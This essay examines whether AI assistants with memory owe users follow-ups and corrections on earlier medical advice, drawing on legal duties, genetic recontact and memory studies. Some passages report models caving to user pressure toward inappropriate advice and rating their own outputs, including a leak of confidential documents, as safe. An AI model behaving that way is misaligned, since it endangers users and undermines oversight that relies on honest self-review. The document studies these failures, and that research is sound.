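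Assistants with memory could have more influence than GPT-4o had in a single chat, but the evidence is mixed. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. They became slightly more willing to take its advice over that time, whether or not it remembered them. Memory did not make people measurably more gullible within the five days. In a test on the last day, those whose chatbot had memory did not accept more impossible suggestions than the control group, though they may have accepted more plausible ones.

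### How long the harm takes

In one well-known case, there were about three months in which an assistant could have followed up. A 60-year-old man who was worried about the effects of table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then used sodium bromide bought on the internet for three months, according to his doctors' report, quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*. *His psychosis was a mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes how he arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. He had bromism, a form of poisoning that was common a century ago, when people took bromide as a sedative. The psychosis it causes is usually reversible.

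Bromide does harm by building up in the body. *What Happens to All the Bromides?*, a note from 1897, describes experiments on people who took it for epilepsy. Their bodies retained large amounts for about 14 to 21 days, then excreted it almost as fast as they took it. This evidence is very old, and the man may have taken a different dose, but it suggests that a message in the first two weeks would have reached him before the bromide peaked. A message in the second month would have been late, but he could still have stopped before he needed a hospital. By the end of the third month, he believed someone was poisoning him and would have been harder to persuade.

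So a check-in at almost any time in the first two months could have helped, if it asked what he was using instead of salt and not just how the diet was going. An assistant with access to his email might have noticed the bromide order. It could also have asked about drowsiness, rashes and loss of appetite. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, a European food safety review, lists these among the effects on adults who took large amounts.

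The doctors could not verify his conversation with ChatGPT, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, which notes that sodium bromide is now used mainly for non-dietary purposes such as cleaning. If ChatGPT mentioned bromide only as a chemical substitute for chloride, an assistant looking back for risky dietary advice might have missed the chat. An assistant able to recognize the risk two weeks later could probably have warned him on the first day.

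Cases like this are also hard to count. Draelos and colleagues point out that after a catastrophe, nobody is likely to search the patient's chat history for the cause.

For the asthma attack in the ChatGPT Health test, by contrast, even a quick follow-up might come too late. The patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and in 28 of 32 responses ChatGPT Health told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. If his breathing failed that night, a check-in the next morning would be useless, and he might be unable to answer one sent an hour after the chat. He needed a better first answer, or at least one that clearly warned him when to call an ambulance. Diabetic ketoacidosis may leave a little more time, so a message the same evening could help, but one three days later could not.

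Published error rates are therefore a poor guide to how much harm follow-up could prevent. Researchers concentrate on emergencies because mistakes there are the most dangerous, but a later message can do the least about those mistakes. Follow-up can help more with slow harms, such as those from a bad diet or an unsuitable medicine. The *BMJ Open* audit covered nutrition, one of the chatbots' weakest subjects, but it did not record how long each bad answer would take to cause harm.

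There is even less evidence on financial and legal advice. *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) counts lost money as well as health scares, but it comes from Uswitch, a price-comparison company, and its figure relies on people's own judgment that AI caused their loss. Luettgau and colleagues cite earlier studies that often found AI legal advice inaccurate, though their own trial did not test it. None of this gives an error rate for current models. Still, some financial harms build slowly enough for a follow-up to help. For example, someone who put their savings in an unsuitable account loses a little each month and can still move the rest.

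### Whether a message would change anything

None of these studies tested whether people change course when an assistant follows up on its own earlier advice. Luettgau and colleagues' trial gives some reason to think they would, since a correction is also advice and about three-quarters of participants said they followed the advice they were given. They were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, as a correction often would. But the participants had chosen their topic and spent 20 minutes on it, unlike someone who glances at a notification.

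People often fail to use good information from a chatbot. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but barely a third of users named one afterwards. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 53% of the patients an AI tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours.

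The assistant might also back down. Mishra and colleagues had some of their simulated users ask for a worse option than the one clinical guidance supported. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in its first reply in 7% of these cases, rising to 42% after one more message from the user and 70% after five turns. The man with the sodium bromide might well have replied that he felt fine and wanted to carry on, and the assistant would have had to hold its position to help him.

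A rough calculation shows that the benefit of follow-up depends heavily on figures nobody has measured. Suppose 1% of people get a potentially harmful answer and three-quarters of them act on it, as in Luettgau and colleagues' trial. Suppose also that one in 20 of those who act would suffer a serious harm that develops slowly enough to be stopped, and that a follow-up message would stop half of these harms. Follow-up would then prevent about 190 serious harms per million people. If the rate were one in 1,000 instead of one in 20, it would prevent about four. Both rates are guesses, yet the results differ fiftyfold. Using Draelos and colleagues' higher rates of unsafe answers would make either total 5 to 13 times as large.

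Even the lower figure could matter because so many people use these products. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to the editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). If the same rates applied to these users, follow-up would prevent more than 800 injuries a week.

If an assistant messaged only the people who had received a harmful answer, it would send about 50 messages per injury prevented, based on the first guess, or about 2,700, based on the second. A real assistant would send more because it would also flag harmless answers, and each false alarm has a downside. It could not find the harmful answers just by looking for ones it had been unsure about. The chatbots in Weilnhammer and colleagues' test reported high confidence in all 23 cases where they rated an emergency as less urgent than it was.

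## Whether users are owed a follow-up

A doctor who discovers that they prescribed the wrong drug should tell the patient, even without evidence of how many injuries such disclosures prevent. If companies that make AI assistants have a similar obligation, they should send some follow-ups even though nobody knows how much harm this would prevent overall. The obligation would fall on the company because an assistant has no money or license to lose. Lawyers and doctors have debated similar obligations for decades, mostly in connection with trustees, dangerous machinery and genetic tests.

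### What a fiduciary would owe

The law requires *fiduciaries*, such as trustees who manage a child's inheritance, to act in another person's interest. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies offering AI assistants for extended use are fiduciaries too. Such a company keeps making choices that affect users' health, time and judgment. Users can't protect themselves against bad choices because they can't inspect the training data or the monitoring. They also depend on the company more as they tell the assistant more.

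A company with this kind of power over a user is a fiduciary only if it has also *undertaken* to act for the user, since employers have such power over employees without being fiduciaries. Lange argues that the company does this through the product's design, by building an assistant to give advice, presenting it as attentive to users' interests and inviting them to rely on it. According to Lange, fiduciary law typically holds people to such an undertaking even if their contract disavows it.

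Lange derives four duties from this. *Loyalty* means not putting the company's interests ahead of the user's. *Care* means making competent decisions and gathering the information they require. *Good faith* means using control over the assistant only for purposes that fit the relationship and the user's reasonable expectations. *Candor* means telling users the facts they need to protect themselves, at the start and when something important changes. Lange proposes mostly internal measures for the company. It should separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behavior, monitor its users as a group for harm that builds up slowly, give notice and reasons before a major change, and keep records that outsiders can review.

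Candor comes close to requiring a message about old advice, which none of these measures provides. Lange applies candor mainly to product changes, such as a new model or a new way of storing memories, but the general duty also covers changes in the user's exposure to risk. Someone who takes ibuprofen with warfarin on the assistant's recommendation faces a serious risk they don't know about. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes would not be enough. Lange argues, in discussing assistants that flatter their users, that people forget a warning they read when they signed up or assume it doesn't apply to the answer in front of them.

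Care could require the company to look for such cases. Lange holds that a company able to detect a pattern of accumulating harm commits a breach by failing to do so, even if it could not have prevented the harm. But Lange has aggregate monitoring in mind, which could reveal that a model often overlooks blood thinners without showing which users it misled. Lange also limits the duty to reasonable inquiry, and wants independent reviewers to judge any claim that further inquiry would cost too much. Lange concedes that looking for harm also gives a company power over its users, because it can see what they can't.

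Good faith counts against check-ins. In one of Lange's examples, a company makes its assistant push back on users more often because it thinks this is good for them. The company expects to lose engagement, and it announces the change and explains why. Lange still considers this a breach, because users never authorized the company to act on its own view of their good. Someone who signed up for an assistant that waits for questions could make the same complaint if it started asking about their back on day five, unless the company let them choose. Loyalty matters most when check-ins also bring users back to the app.

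The weakest premise is that the company has made an undertaking to the user. This is plausible when someone has confided in an assistant for months, and Lange says a general-purpose assistant used in this way qualifies. It is less plausible when someone asks a single question about back pain. Lange treats fiduciary status as all or nothing, so if one question doesn't meet the threshold, the company owes that person no fiduciary duty, even though the tablets are just as dangerous for them.

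Legal scholars have long disagreed about a broader version of the idea. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Khan and Pozen objected that this would conflict with the duties directors owe to shareholders. They wrote that the model "could cure at most a small fraction of the problems" with online platforms (quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, 2021). They also feared that it would make people complacent about the platforms' power and lead them to give up too early on stronger regulation.

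Lange responds by narrowing the claim to products that people come to rely on over time, and by offering it as an addition to regulation. This deals with the worry about complacency better than the one about shareholders. A correction costs a company little to send, but it is embarrassing and could lead to a lawsuit, so executives who answer to shareholders have a reason to keep quiet. A statute could override that reason, but Lange's framework could not, because it concerns how companies should organize themselves and gives individual users no legal remedy.

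### The duty to warn after a sale

American product law contains a narrower obligation that requires no special relationship. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) sets out when a seller must warn people about a danger after the sale. A Restatement is a summary of legal principles by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and it becomes law in a state only if the courts there adopt it. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2003), the lead drafters called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty", and tried to make clear when the duty would apply.

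The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court applied those limits in *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001). In 1988, Lewis lost four fingers to a snow blower that Ariens had made and sold in 1966. He had bought it from a friend's sister in 1982. Studies in 1971 and 1975 had described snow blower accidents and recommended warnings. The court adopted section 10 but ruled that Ariens had no duty to warn Lewis, because he belonged to a group "too diffuse and too large" for a manufacturer to identify.

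A seller has the duty only if all four of the section's conditions hold. An assistant with memory would meet several of them more easily than Ariens could.

| Condition | The snow blower | Ibuprofen and warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| The seller is aware of a serious danger in the product, or "reasonably should know" of it. | Published studies had described the accidents by 1975. | The company's records contain both the recommendation and the user's mention of warfarin, but perhaps nobody has connected them. |
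| The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume they don't know of the risk. | Ariens had no practical way to identify a second-hand buyer. | The company knows which account received the advice, and the user has shown no sign of knowing that the drugs interact. |
| A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it. | A warning in the 1970s would not have reached Lewis, who bought the machine in 1982. | The assistant can send a notification or speak up in the next chat, and the user can stop taking the tablets. |
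| The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning. | The injuries were severe, but Ariens might have had to repeat public warnings for years. | Internal bleeding can kill, and a message costs very little. |

The Restatement's commentary, which the court quotes, calls the costs of finding and contacting users years after a sale "often daunting". User accounts and memory remove most of those costs. A company that keeps no record of its users' chats is in much the same position as Ariens, so the argument that users are owed a follow-up is far weaker for an assistant without memory.

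When an assistant has memory, the hardest condition to judge is what the company should have known. The company may store millions of chats that no employee has read, and a court would have to decide whether it "reasonably should know" what they contain. As it becomes cheaper to have a model compare old recommendations with new facts, a company will find it harder to defend not doing so. The duty does have a useful limit, because the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court notes that it covers substantial dangers and not safety improvements. A company would therefore not have to contact everyone with back pain just because a newer model would give them slightly better advice.

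Section 10 may not apply to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, the court treated the Character.AI chatbot as a product, according to McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026). But it did so only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. Bad medical advice looks more like an idea or expression, although a lawyer could argue that failing to check the user's recorded medicines is a defect in the app. The company settled the case in January 2026. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still an open question whether the chatbot was a product, and finds that courts have not adopted any general duty for generative AI.

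The law may be moving toward such a duty. The law firm McGuireWoods thinks courts could plausibly require companies to keep warning people about software because companies keep updating it. A new European Union directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). American states differ even on ordinary machinery. Iowa's highest court has adopted section 10, which recognizes a duty to warn after a sale, while a federal appeals court concluded that Nebraska would not impose one.

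In a pending lawsuit, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, which led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* summarizes the complaint). CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. If the allegations are true, a correction during the delay could have sent him to a doctor. OpenAI would have had little trouble identifying or reaching him, since he was using its product. It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have known at the time that the advice was dangerous.

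### When a genetic test result changes

Geneticists face a version of this problem, though usually nobody has made a mistake. A laboratory that finds an unusual variant in a patient's DNA classifies it as harmful, harmless or uncertain based on the evidence at the time. Later research can change the classification, and by then the patient may not have seen the clinic for years. *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation* (Sentell and Zawati, 2025) cites a study of people tested for inherited cancer risks, in which 7% had a variant reclassified. About 12% of those changes could have significantly altered the person's care.

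*Patient re-contact after revision of genomic test results* (David, Best and colleagues, 2019), a statement from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, concludes that doctors have an ethical obligation at least to try to reach the patient when a revised result could meaningfully change their care. It finds no clear legal duty. It says the laboratory should tell the doctor who ordered the test, the doctor should make reasonable efforts to reach the patient, and the patient should keep their contact details up to date. Patients may also decline to be contacted. For research participants, the American Society of Human Genetics' *Recontacting Participants after Reinterpretation of Genetic and Genomic Research Results* (2019) recommends an attempt within six months, limited to a "good faith effort".

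The European Society of Human Genetics is more cautious. Its recommendations, *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services* (Carrieri, Howard and colleagues, 2018), describe recontacting patients as desirable where possible, "even though currently there is no duty to do so". Clinics lack the staff and computer systems to find everyone affected, and recontacting former patients leaves less time for new ones. If clinics rely on patients to ask for updates, the educated and well-off will ask most. The news can also cause distress, and some people would prefer not to know.

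The courts have gone no further than the professional societies. In *Reclassification of Genetic Test Results*, Clayton (2021) described growing support for a legal duty to reinterpret results and contact patients, but considered the matter unresolved. Four years later, Sentell and Zawati found no law requiring routine reinterpretation and no court that had held anyone liable for failing to do it. In *Williams v. Quest*, a child died after a laboratory classified a variant that it later judged harmful. The laboratory won because there was too little evidence that the classification caused the death. A user who sues over a missing correction would also have to show that the correction would have prevented the injury.

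The reasons for limiting the duty apply less well to an AI company. David and colleagues expected that legal requirements might change as electronic messages make patients easier to reach, and an assistant can already reach its users. A warning about ibuprofen is also likely to cause less distress than news about an inherited disease. But a message that takes little effort to send may achieve less. Carrieri and colleagues describe a Dutch study that offered new tests to the parents of children with intellectual disabilities. About 36% of those the clinic telephoned made an appointment, compared with 4% of those who got a letter.

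Geneticists also distinguish between looking for changes and reporting them. European guidelines do not require laboratories to reanalyze old data systematically, but a laboratory that reclassifies a genetic variant has to reissue its reports and tell the doctors of patients who may have that variant. By analogy, an AI company would not have to reread every old chat, but if it learned that one of its models had been recommending ibuprofen to people on warfarin, it would have to find those people and tell them.

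Lange's duty of care requires more, because it does not excuse a company for failing to learn what it reasonably could. The disagreement is partly about cost. Having a model reread chats should be much cheaper than having specialists review genomes, which favors Lange's position. But to meet this duty, the company would have to search conversations that users may have thought were over, which could easily violate their privacy.

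### The case against an obligation

A person who took ibuprofen because the assistant overlooked their warfarin has not decided to run the risk. A correction gives them the information they need to decide, and they remain free to ignore it. Many adults would not want an assistant to supervise them, though, and repeated questions would be patronizing to someone who knows ibuprofen is risky for them and has decided to take it anyway.

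There is some evidence that patients welcome news of a changed result. *Not Forgotten* (Gupta, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 patients whose genetic results had changed, many of whom saw the new contact as a sign of continuing care. The sample was small, everyone in it had agreed to be interviewed, and the news came from a clinic rather than from software. It would be sensible to let users refuse check-ins and corrections separately.

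Another objection is that if an assistant corrects some of its mistakes, users may assume that whatever it has not corrected is safe, and stop checking for themselves. The harm depends on how careful they would otherwise have been. Suppose that of 100 users who get dangerous advice, 20 would have discovered the danger in time, but half of these stop checking because they trust the assistant to tell them. If the assistant is equally likely to warn careful and careless users, it must warn about 11 of the 100 to make up for the lost checking. If 80 would have discovered the danger, it must warn about 67. Follow-up is therefore most likely to backfire where users already check carefully, perhaps with a pharmacist or a lawyer.

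David and colleagues tell doctors to explain, in conversation and in writing, that they cannot promise to contact the patient about a changed result. An assistant could give a similar warning, though users might forget it. The warning would probably work better as part of the safety-netting, where the assistant could tell the user not to wait for a message before asking about a new medicine.

Developers might also take less care with the first answer if they know they can correct it later. Product law partly addresses this risk, because a duty to warn after the sale adds to the seller's duties at the time of sale. Ariens had no later duty to warn Lewis, but it still paid $205,000 plus interest because a jury found that the snow blower had not been reasonably safe when it left the company in 1966. Likewise, follow-up should not excuse a bad first answer. Many harms, such as those from an untreated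 asthma attack, happen too fast for a correction anyway. Each correction also shows the developer a mistake to fix.

But a duty that applies only to errors a company knows about gives the company an incentive not to look for them. Lange anticipates a related excuse, that a company built its system to be unable to detect harm in order to protect its users' privacy. Lange accepts this if privacy was the real reason, but not if the company wanted to avoid finding out, so the company should have to document its reasons. Outsiders may still find it hard to tell whether the documented reasons are the real ones.

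Companies will probably care most about the objection that admitting an error invites lawsuits. A correction is a written record that the advice was dangerous, and if the user has already started bleeding when it arrives, their lawyer will quote it. A company that starts sending corrections may also create an expectation that it will continue, and perhaps a legal duty to do so. Carrieri and colleagues report that some Italian genetics centers did not adopt a written consent form for recontact, partly because they feared lawsuits if they then failed to make contact.

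Staying silent also carries legal risk. In October 2026, Texas sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot often gives harmful advice (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). A company that knew of a specific danger and said nothing would be in a worse position than one that sent a warning, and if the warning prevents the injury, there is much less to sue over. Carrieri and colleagues found that some clinicians feared liability whether or not they recontacted patients, so fear of liability does not clearly favor silence. Legal exposure might make a company reluctant to tell a user about a mistake, but it does not show that the user has no claim to know. Legislators who want companies to send corrections could limit how plaintiffs may use them in court.

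### Correcting and monitoring

Suppose a pedestrian tells a driver that the bridge ahead is open, then notices a sign saying it is closed. If the driver is still waiting at the traffic light, the pedestrian should run over and say so, but does not have to phone that evening to ask whether the driver got home.

A duty to correct your own error rests on a few modest premises: you told somebody something that puts them in danger, you now know it, they may still be relying on it, and you can easily tell them. The duty holds even between strangers, so it covers the user who asked a single question about back pain, whom Lange's argument might leave out. American courts mostly don't require bystanders to rescue strangers, but that rule doesn't protect people who caused the danger. If the harm could happen before the user next opens the app, the same premises support sending an unprompted message.

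A company has a duty to monitor how someone is doing only if it has taken some responsibility for the user's welfare, the user has agreed to the attention, and the assistant can do something useful with what it learns. A product that a patient uses with their clinic to manage heart failure may meet these conditions. For ordinary users, all three are doubtful, including whether the assistant could help. Routine calls from nurses have not measurably reduced hospital readmissions, so it is hard to argue that companies owe everyone an automated version.

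The case is less clear if the user started warfarin after the assistant recommended ibuprofen, because the assistant made no error. But the user is still following its recommendation, and if they mention the warfarin in a later chat, the company has the fact that makes the recommendation dangerous. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had suggested in an earlier case that manufacturers may have to warn of dangers they discover later even in a properly designed product, and geneticists reach a similar conclusion about results that were reasonable when the laboratory issued them. So the user has a good claim to a correction too. The claim is weaker if the assistant could learn about the warfarin only by searching their email for prescriptions or questioning them regularly. The user should agree to that kind of monitoring first.

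A check-in can also make up for an error. A careful adviser would ask about other medicines before recommending ibuprofen. If the assistant did not, asking on day five completes the original advice. The company owes the user that question almost as clearly as it owes a correction, but it does not owe them a message asking how their back feels.

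## Remembering the advice and rechecking its risks

An assistant can't correct its advice about ibuprofen unless it knows, two weeks later, that it gave that advice. It also needs to know who the advice was for and why it seemed safe. The assistant could write a short note at the time, so that a later check doesn't have to reread the whole conversation. For the back-pain case, such an *advice record* might look like this:

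| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | Over-the-counter ibuprofen for back pain, with the date of the chat |
| Person | The user, who wrote "my back" |
| Facts it relied on | An adult. Mentioned no other medicines, but the assistant did not ask. |
| What could go wrong | Serious internal bleeding |
| What would change the advice | A blood thinner such as warfarin, a past stomach ulcer, kidney disease, pregnancy |
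| Risk window | As long as the user takes ibuprofen |
| Did the user act on it? | Unknown |
| When to delete | When the user says they have stopped, or after three months |

A careless summary would get the facts wrong. It could turn "mentioned no other medicines" into "takes no other medicines", when the user could be on warfarin and not have said so. An assistant that has to record this fact during the conversation might also notice that it never asked about other medicines, while the user is still there to answer.

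Later checks take little computation if the assistant has listed what would change its advice. When the user mentions warfarin in the packing chat, the software only has to compare one new fact with a few short lists. Each list would also make a good safety-netting warning, so the assistant could show it to the user on the first day.

The assistant will rarely know whether the user acted on its advice. About three-quarters of people in Luettgau and colleagues' trial said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so it is fair to guess that the user did too. The assistant should still record this as "unknown", because otherwise it may warn someone about tablets they never bought.

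The three-month limit is a judgment call. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide used it for about three months, so a limit of a few weeks could have been too short for him. But someone who finds the leftover ibuprofen a year later will get no message and have to remember the original warning.

### What ordinary memory keeps

Current memory features mostly store facts about the user rather than advice the assistant gave. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists what Claude remembers, such as the user's role and projects, the people and places in their life, and how they like to communicate. Everything on the list concerns the user or their work, and none of it is advice from Claude. OpenAI similarly describes ChatGPT's memory as holding "relevant preferences and details". Either product might save a note that the user takes ibuprofen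 for back pain. The note would help, but it would probably omit that the assistant had suggested the ibuprofen and had never asked about other medicines.

The advice remains in the old chat, which the assistant may be able to search. But OpenAI says ChatGPT searches a user's history only when earlier context is likely to improve the answer. A request for a packing list is unlikely to trigger a search for a chat about back pain. The danger comes from a connection between two chats on different subjects, which a search for similar conversations could easily miss.

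*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analyzed ChatGPT histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. The histories contained 7,051 memory entries from 766 users. ChatGPT had saved 95% of the entries without a recognizable request such as "remember this", and a language model classed 41% as containing health information.

The health entries offer limited material for follow-ups, because 62% of them mainly gave background details such as age or occupation. Only 125 entries, under 2% of the total, were mainly about symptoms or physical condition. The study covers an older version of ChatGPT's memory. The newer version continually updates a broad summary and may keep a different mix.

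### OpenAI's safety summaries

The closest thing to an advice record in a major product is the *safety summaries* feature that OpenAI announced in May 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these summaries as short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to other people. As in the warfarin case, a new message may look harmless until the assistant connects it with an earlier chat.

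When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a summary. OpenAI keeps it for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT might then try to calm the situation, refuse to give dangerous details or suggest something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long ChatGPT should use it. OpenAI's announcement does not give the exact triggers or the time limit.

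OpenAI tested the feature on difficult simulated cases in which the risk became clear only across several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If ChatGPT had responded safely half the time before, a 39% improvement would raise that to about 70% if the figure is relative, or 89% if it is in percentage points. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

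OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. That accuracy score could mean that most summaries contain a small error, or that five in six are perfect and the sixth is badly wrong. Factual errors matter more for follow-up than for OpenAI's current use. If a faulty summary makes ChatGPT a little too careful, the user may never notice, but a faulty advice record could lead the assistant to tell someone to stop taking a medicine they need.

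Safety summaries fall well short of follow-up because they record signs that the user may be in danger or may endanger others, not what ChatGPT advised. OpenAI says they make later replies more careful, but doesn't say they prompt ChatGPT to raise anything itself. It says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety, but doesn't mention everyday medical advice. Still, the feature shows that a company can run a separate memory for safety, with its own model, a narrow scope and a time limit. An advice record could use the same design.

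### How records go wrong

Facts in an assistant's memory can go out of date. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory could record a passing complaint as a lasting trait, as in the entry that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". An assistant relying on that entry might ask about the cough months after it cleared up. Some people take warfarin for only a few months after a blood clot, so an undated note that the user takes it will eventually cause false alarms. An old note that the user takes no other medicines can cause the assistant to miss a real risk if the user has since started one. Every fact in the record needs a date, and the assistant should confirm old facts before acting on them.

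The assistant can also attribute a fact to the wrong person. A user might ask about their father's bad back and later mention their own warfarin, or ask about their own back and mention their father's warfarin. If the assistant mixes up the two people, it will warn about combining ibuprofen and warfarin when nobody is taking both. It could instead say that it suggested ibuprofen for a bad back and ask whether the person taking it also takes warfarin.

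A patient's medical record sometimes conflicts with what the patient says. Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Verily, a health technology company, in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*. Medical records are often out of date, but patients also misremember things. Most memory systems accept the user's latest statement. If a patient says they have stopped taking a prescribed drug, such a system removes the drug from its notes, even though somebody should find out why they stopped.

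Verily's system keeps the patient's statements separate from the medical record and compares the two after each message. It classifies each new statement as agreeing with the record, contradicting it, adding something the record lacks, or having no medical relevance. It gives less weight to an old list of medicines but still relies on an old record of an allergy. This happens in the background during ordinary wellness coaching, so the patient doesn't have to sit through a medical interview.

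Pugh and colleagues tested the system on 675 coaching sessions with 26 patients, combining real text messages with invented medical situations. Tested on its own, the comparison step caught 84% of the planted discrepancies and 87% of those that threatened the patient's safety. Performance fell by 13.6% when it relied on notes the system had extracted from the conversations, because the notes had lost clinical details. The system used GPT-4o, an old model, and clinicians did not decide which discrepancies counted as serious. Newer models would probably take better notes. Even so, linking each advice record to the original chat would be sensible, so that a later check can use the user's exact words.

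The most dangerous error is to store bad advice as fact. Suppose the user says the ibuprofen is working well. The assistant might save "ibuprofen relieves this user's back pain", which is accurate but omits the risk of bleeding. If the user later starts warfarin, that note could lead the assistant to recommend ibuprofen again.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle memories like this. One part of the test has 108 cases on subjects such as health, finance and food safety. For each case, the model got a set of memories, some correct and some subtly misleading, such as a note that described a medicine as relieving headaches but left out who should avoid it. The model then answered three rounds of related questions, and each answer was added to its memory before the next round. Another AI model judged the answers and counted any that played down the risk as unsafe.

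In the first round, the misleading memories raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe answers from 27% without memory to 67% with it. GPT-5's rate with memory was 49%. The researchers also simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice. With this feedback, GPT-5's rate rose to 78% by the third round, compared with 59% without the feedback. Real users could have a similar effect. Someone whose back feels better will praise the ibuprofen, but their praise isn't evidence that it is safe with warfarin.

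Telling the models to be critical of their memories helped a little, lowering the average first-round rate from 76% to 56%. Giving them web search and a tool for correcting memories worked better. GPT-5's first-round rate fell to 16% and Gemini's to 19%, which was lower than Gemini's rate with no memory. Much of this improvement may come from web search, since the models could look up the facts.

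Even with the correction tool, GPT-5's rate climbed to 46% by the third round when feedback was biased, and most models got worse at recognizing misleading memories as the rounds went on. Xie and colleagues designed the memories to mislead and tested older models, so these rates do not predict how often current assistants make mistakes.

The results suggest that the assistant should store its recommendation as something it said, with the date and its reasons, and not as a fact about the user. They also suggest that when the assistant sends a correction, it should update every note based on the old advice. Otherwise it could tell the user on Monday to stop taking ibuprofen and suggest ibuprofen again on Friday.

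### Who rechecks the advice

When a new fact matches an advice record, the simplest option is to have the model that gave the advice check whether it is still safe, but models tend to judge their own work too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate pieces of code and other actions. The same item appeared sometimes as the model's own earlier output in the conversation and sometimes as text from the user in a new conversation.

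Models generally rated their output as safer and more correct when it was presented as their own. In one test, models wrote software fixes and then rated their correctness. In a new conversation, a model had a 99% chance of rating a working fix above a broken one. That chance fell to 92% when the fix appeared in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably reduce this bias.

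Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to arise when the code appears as the model's own earlier turn. A background check can avoid this fairly easily by copying the old advice into a new conversation and asking for a review. The risk is greater when someone keeps all their health questions in one long chat, because the assistant then reads the ibuprofen advice as its own earlier turn. The product should still run the check separately in that case. Khullar and colleagues mostly studied code and computer tasks, and nobody seems to have tested whether models are equally lenient about medical advice they gave weeks ago.

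A new conversation doesn't help if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A newer model might have it, so each model upgrade is a natural time to recheck the records still open. But a newer model from the same company may share some of the older one's blind spots, and Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models preferred the output of similar systems.

A newer model's advice will also differ from old advice in unimportant ways. It might recommend a different painkiller, for instance, or stretching. If the company asks the model whether it would give the same advice today, the model will flag many harmless answers. A better question is whether the old advice could seriously harm this person if they are still following it.

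For medicines, the checker could be the kind of software pharmacies already use to look up drug interactions in a database, rather than a language model. It would flag ibuprofen with warfarin every time, but it needs the correct names of both drugs, which is another reason for the assistant to record them when it gives the advice. Such software also produces many trivial warnings, so a language model might still have to judge which ones matter for this user. Leases and career advice have no equivalent database, so the best option there is probably to have a different model read the case in a new conversation.

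### What the record costs in privacy

Even a short record of advice about ibuprofen is a health record, and records of some other kinds of advice would be far more revealing. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, quotes an entry saying that a named user has "a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". An assistant that followed up on advice about someone's mental health or marriage would need notes at least as personal as this. Zaman and Hoque point out that details scattered across hundreds of chats identify a person less easily than the same details in one profile. They also worry about data leaks, compromised accounts and devices that a family shares.

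Anthropic deals with this by not having Claude save information about health, race, religious beliefs, politics or similar subjects unless the user turns on a setting, according to *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. By default, Claude's memory would include neither the ibuprofen nor the warfarin. The setting is not retroactive, so if someone turns it on after the chat about back pain, Claude will still have no record of the ibuprofen. Claude never saves some information, including criminal history and immigration status, so a user who got risky immigration advice could not count on its memory for a follow-up, even if they wanted one.

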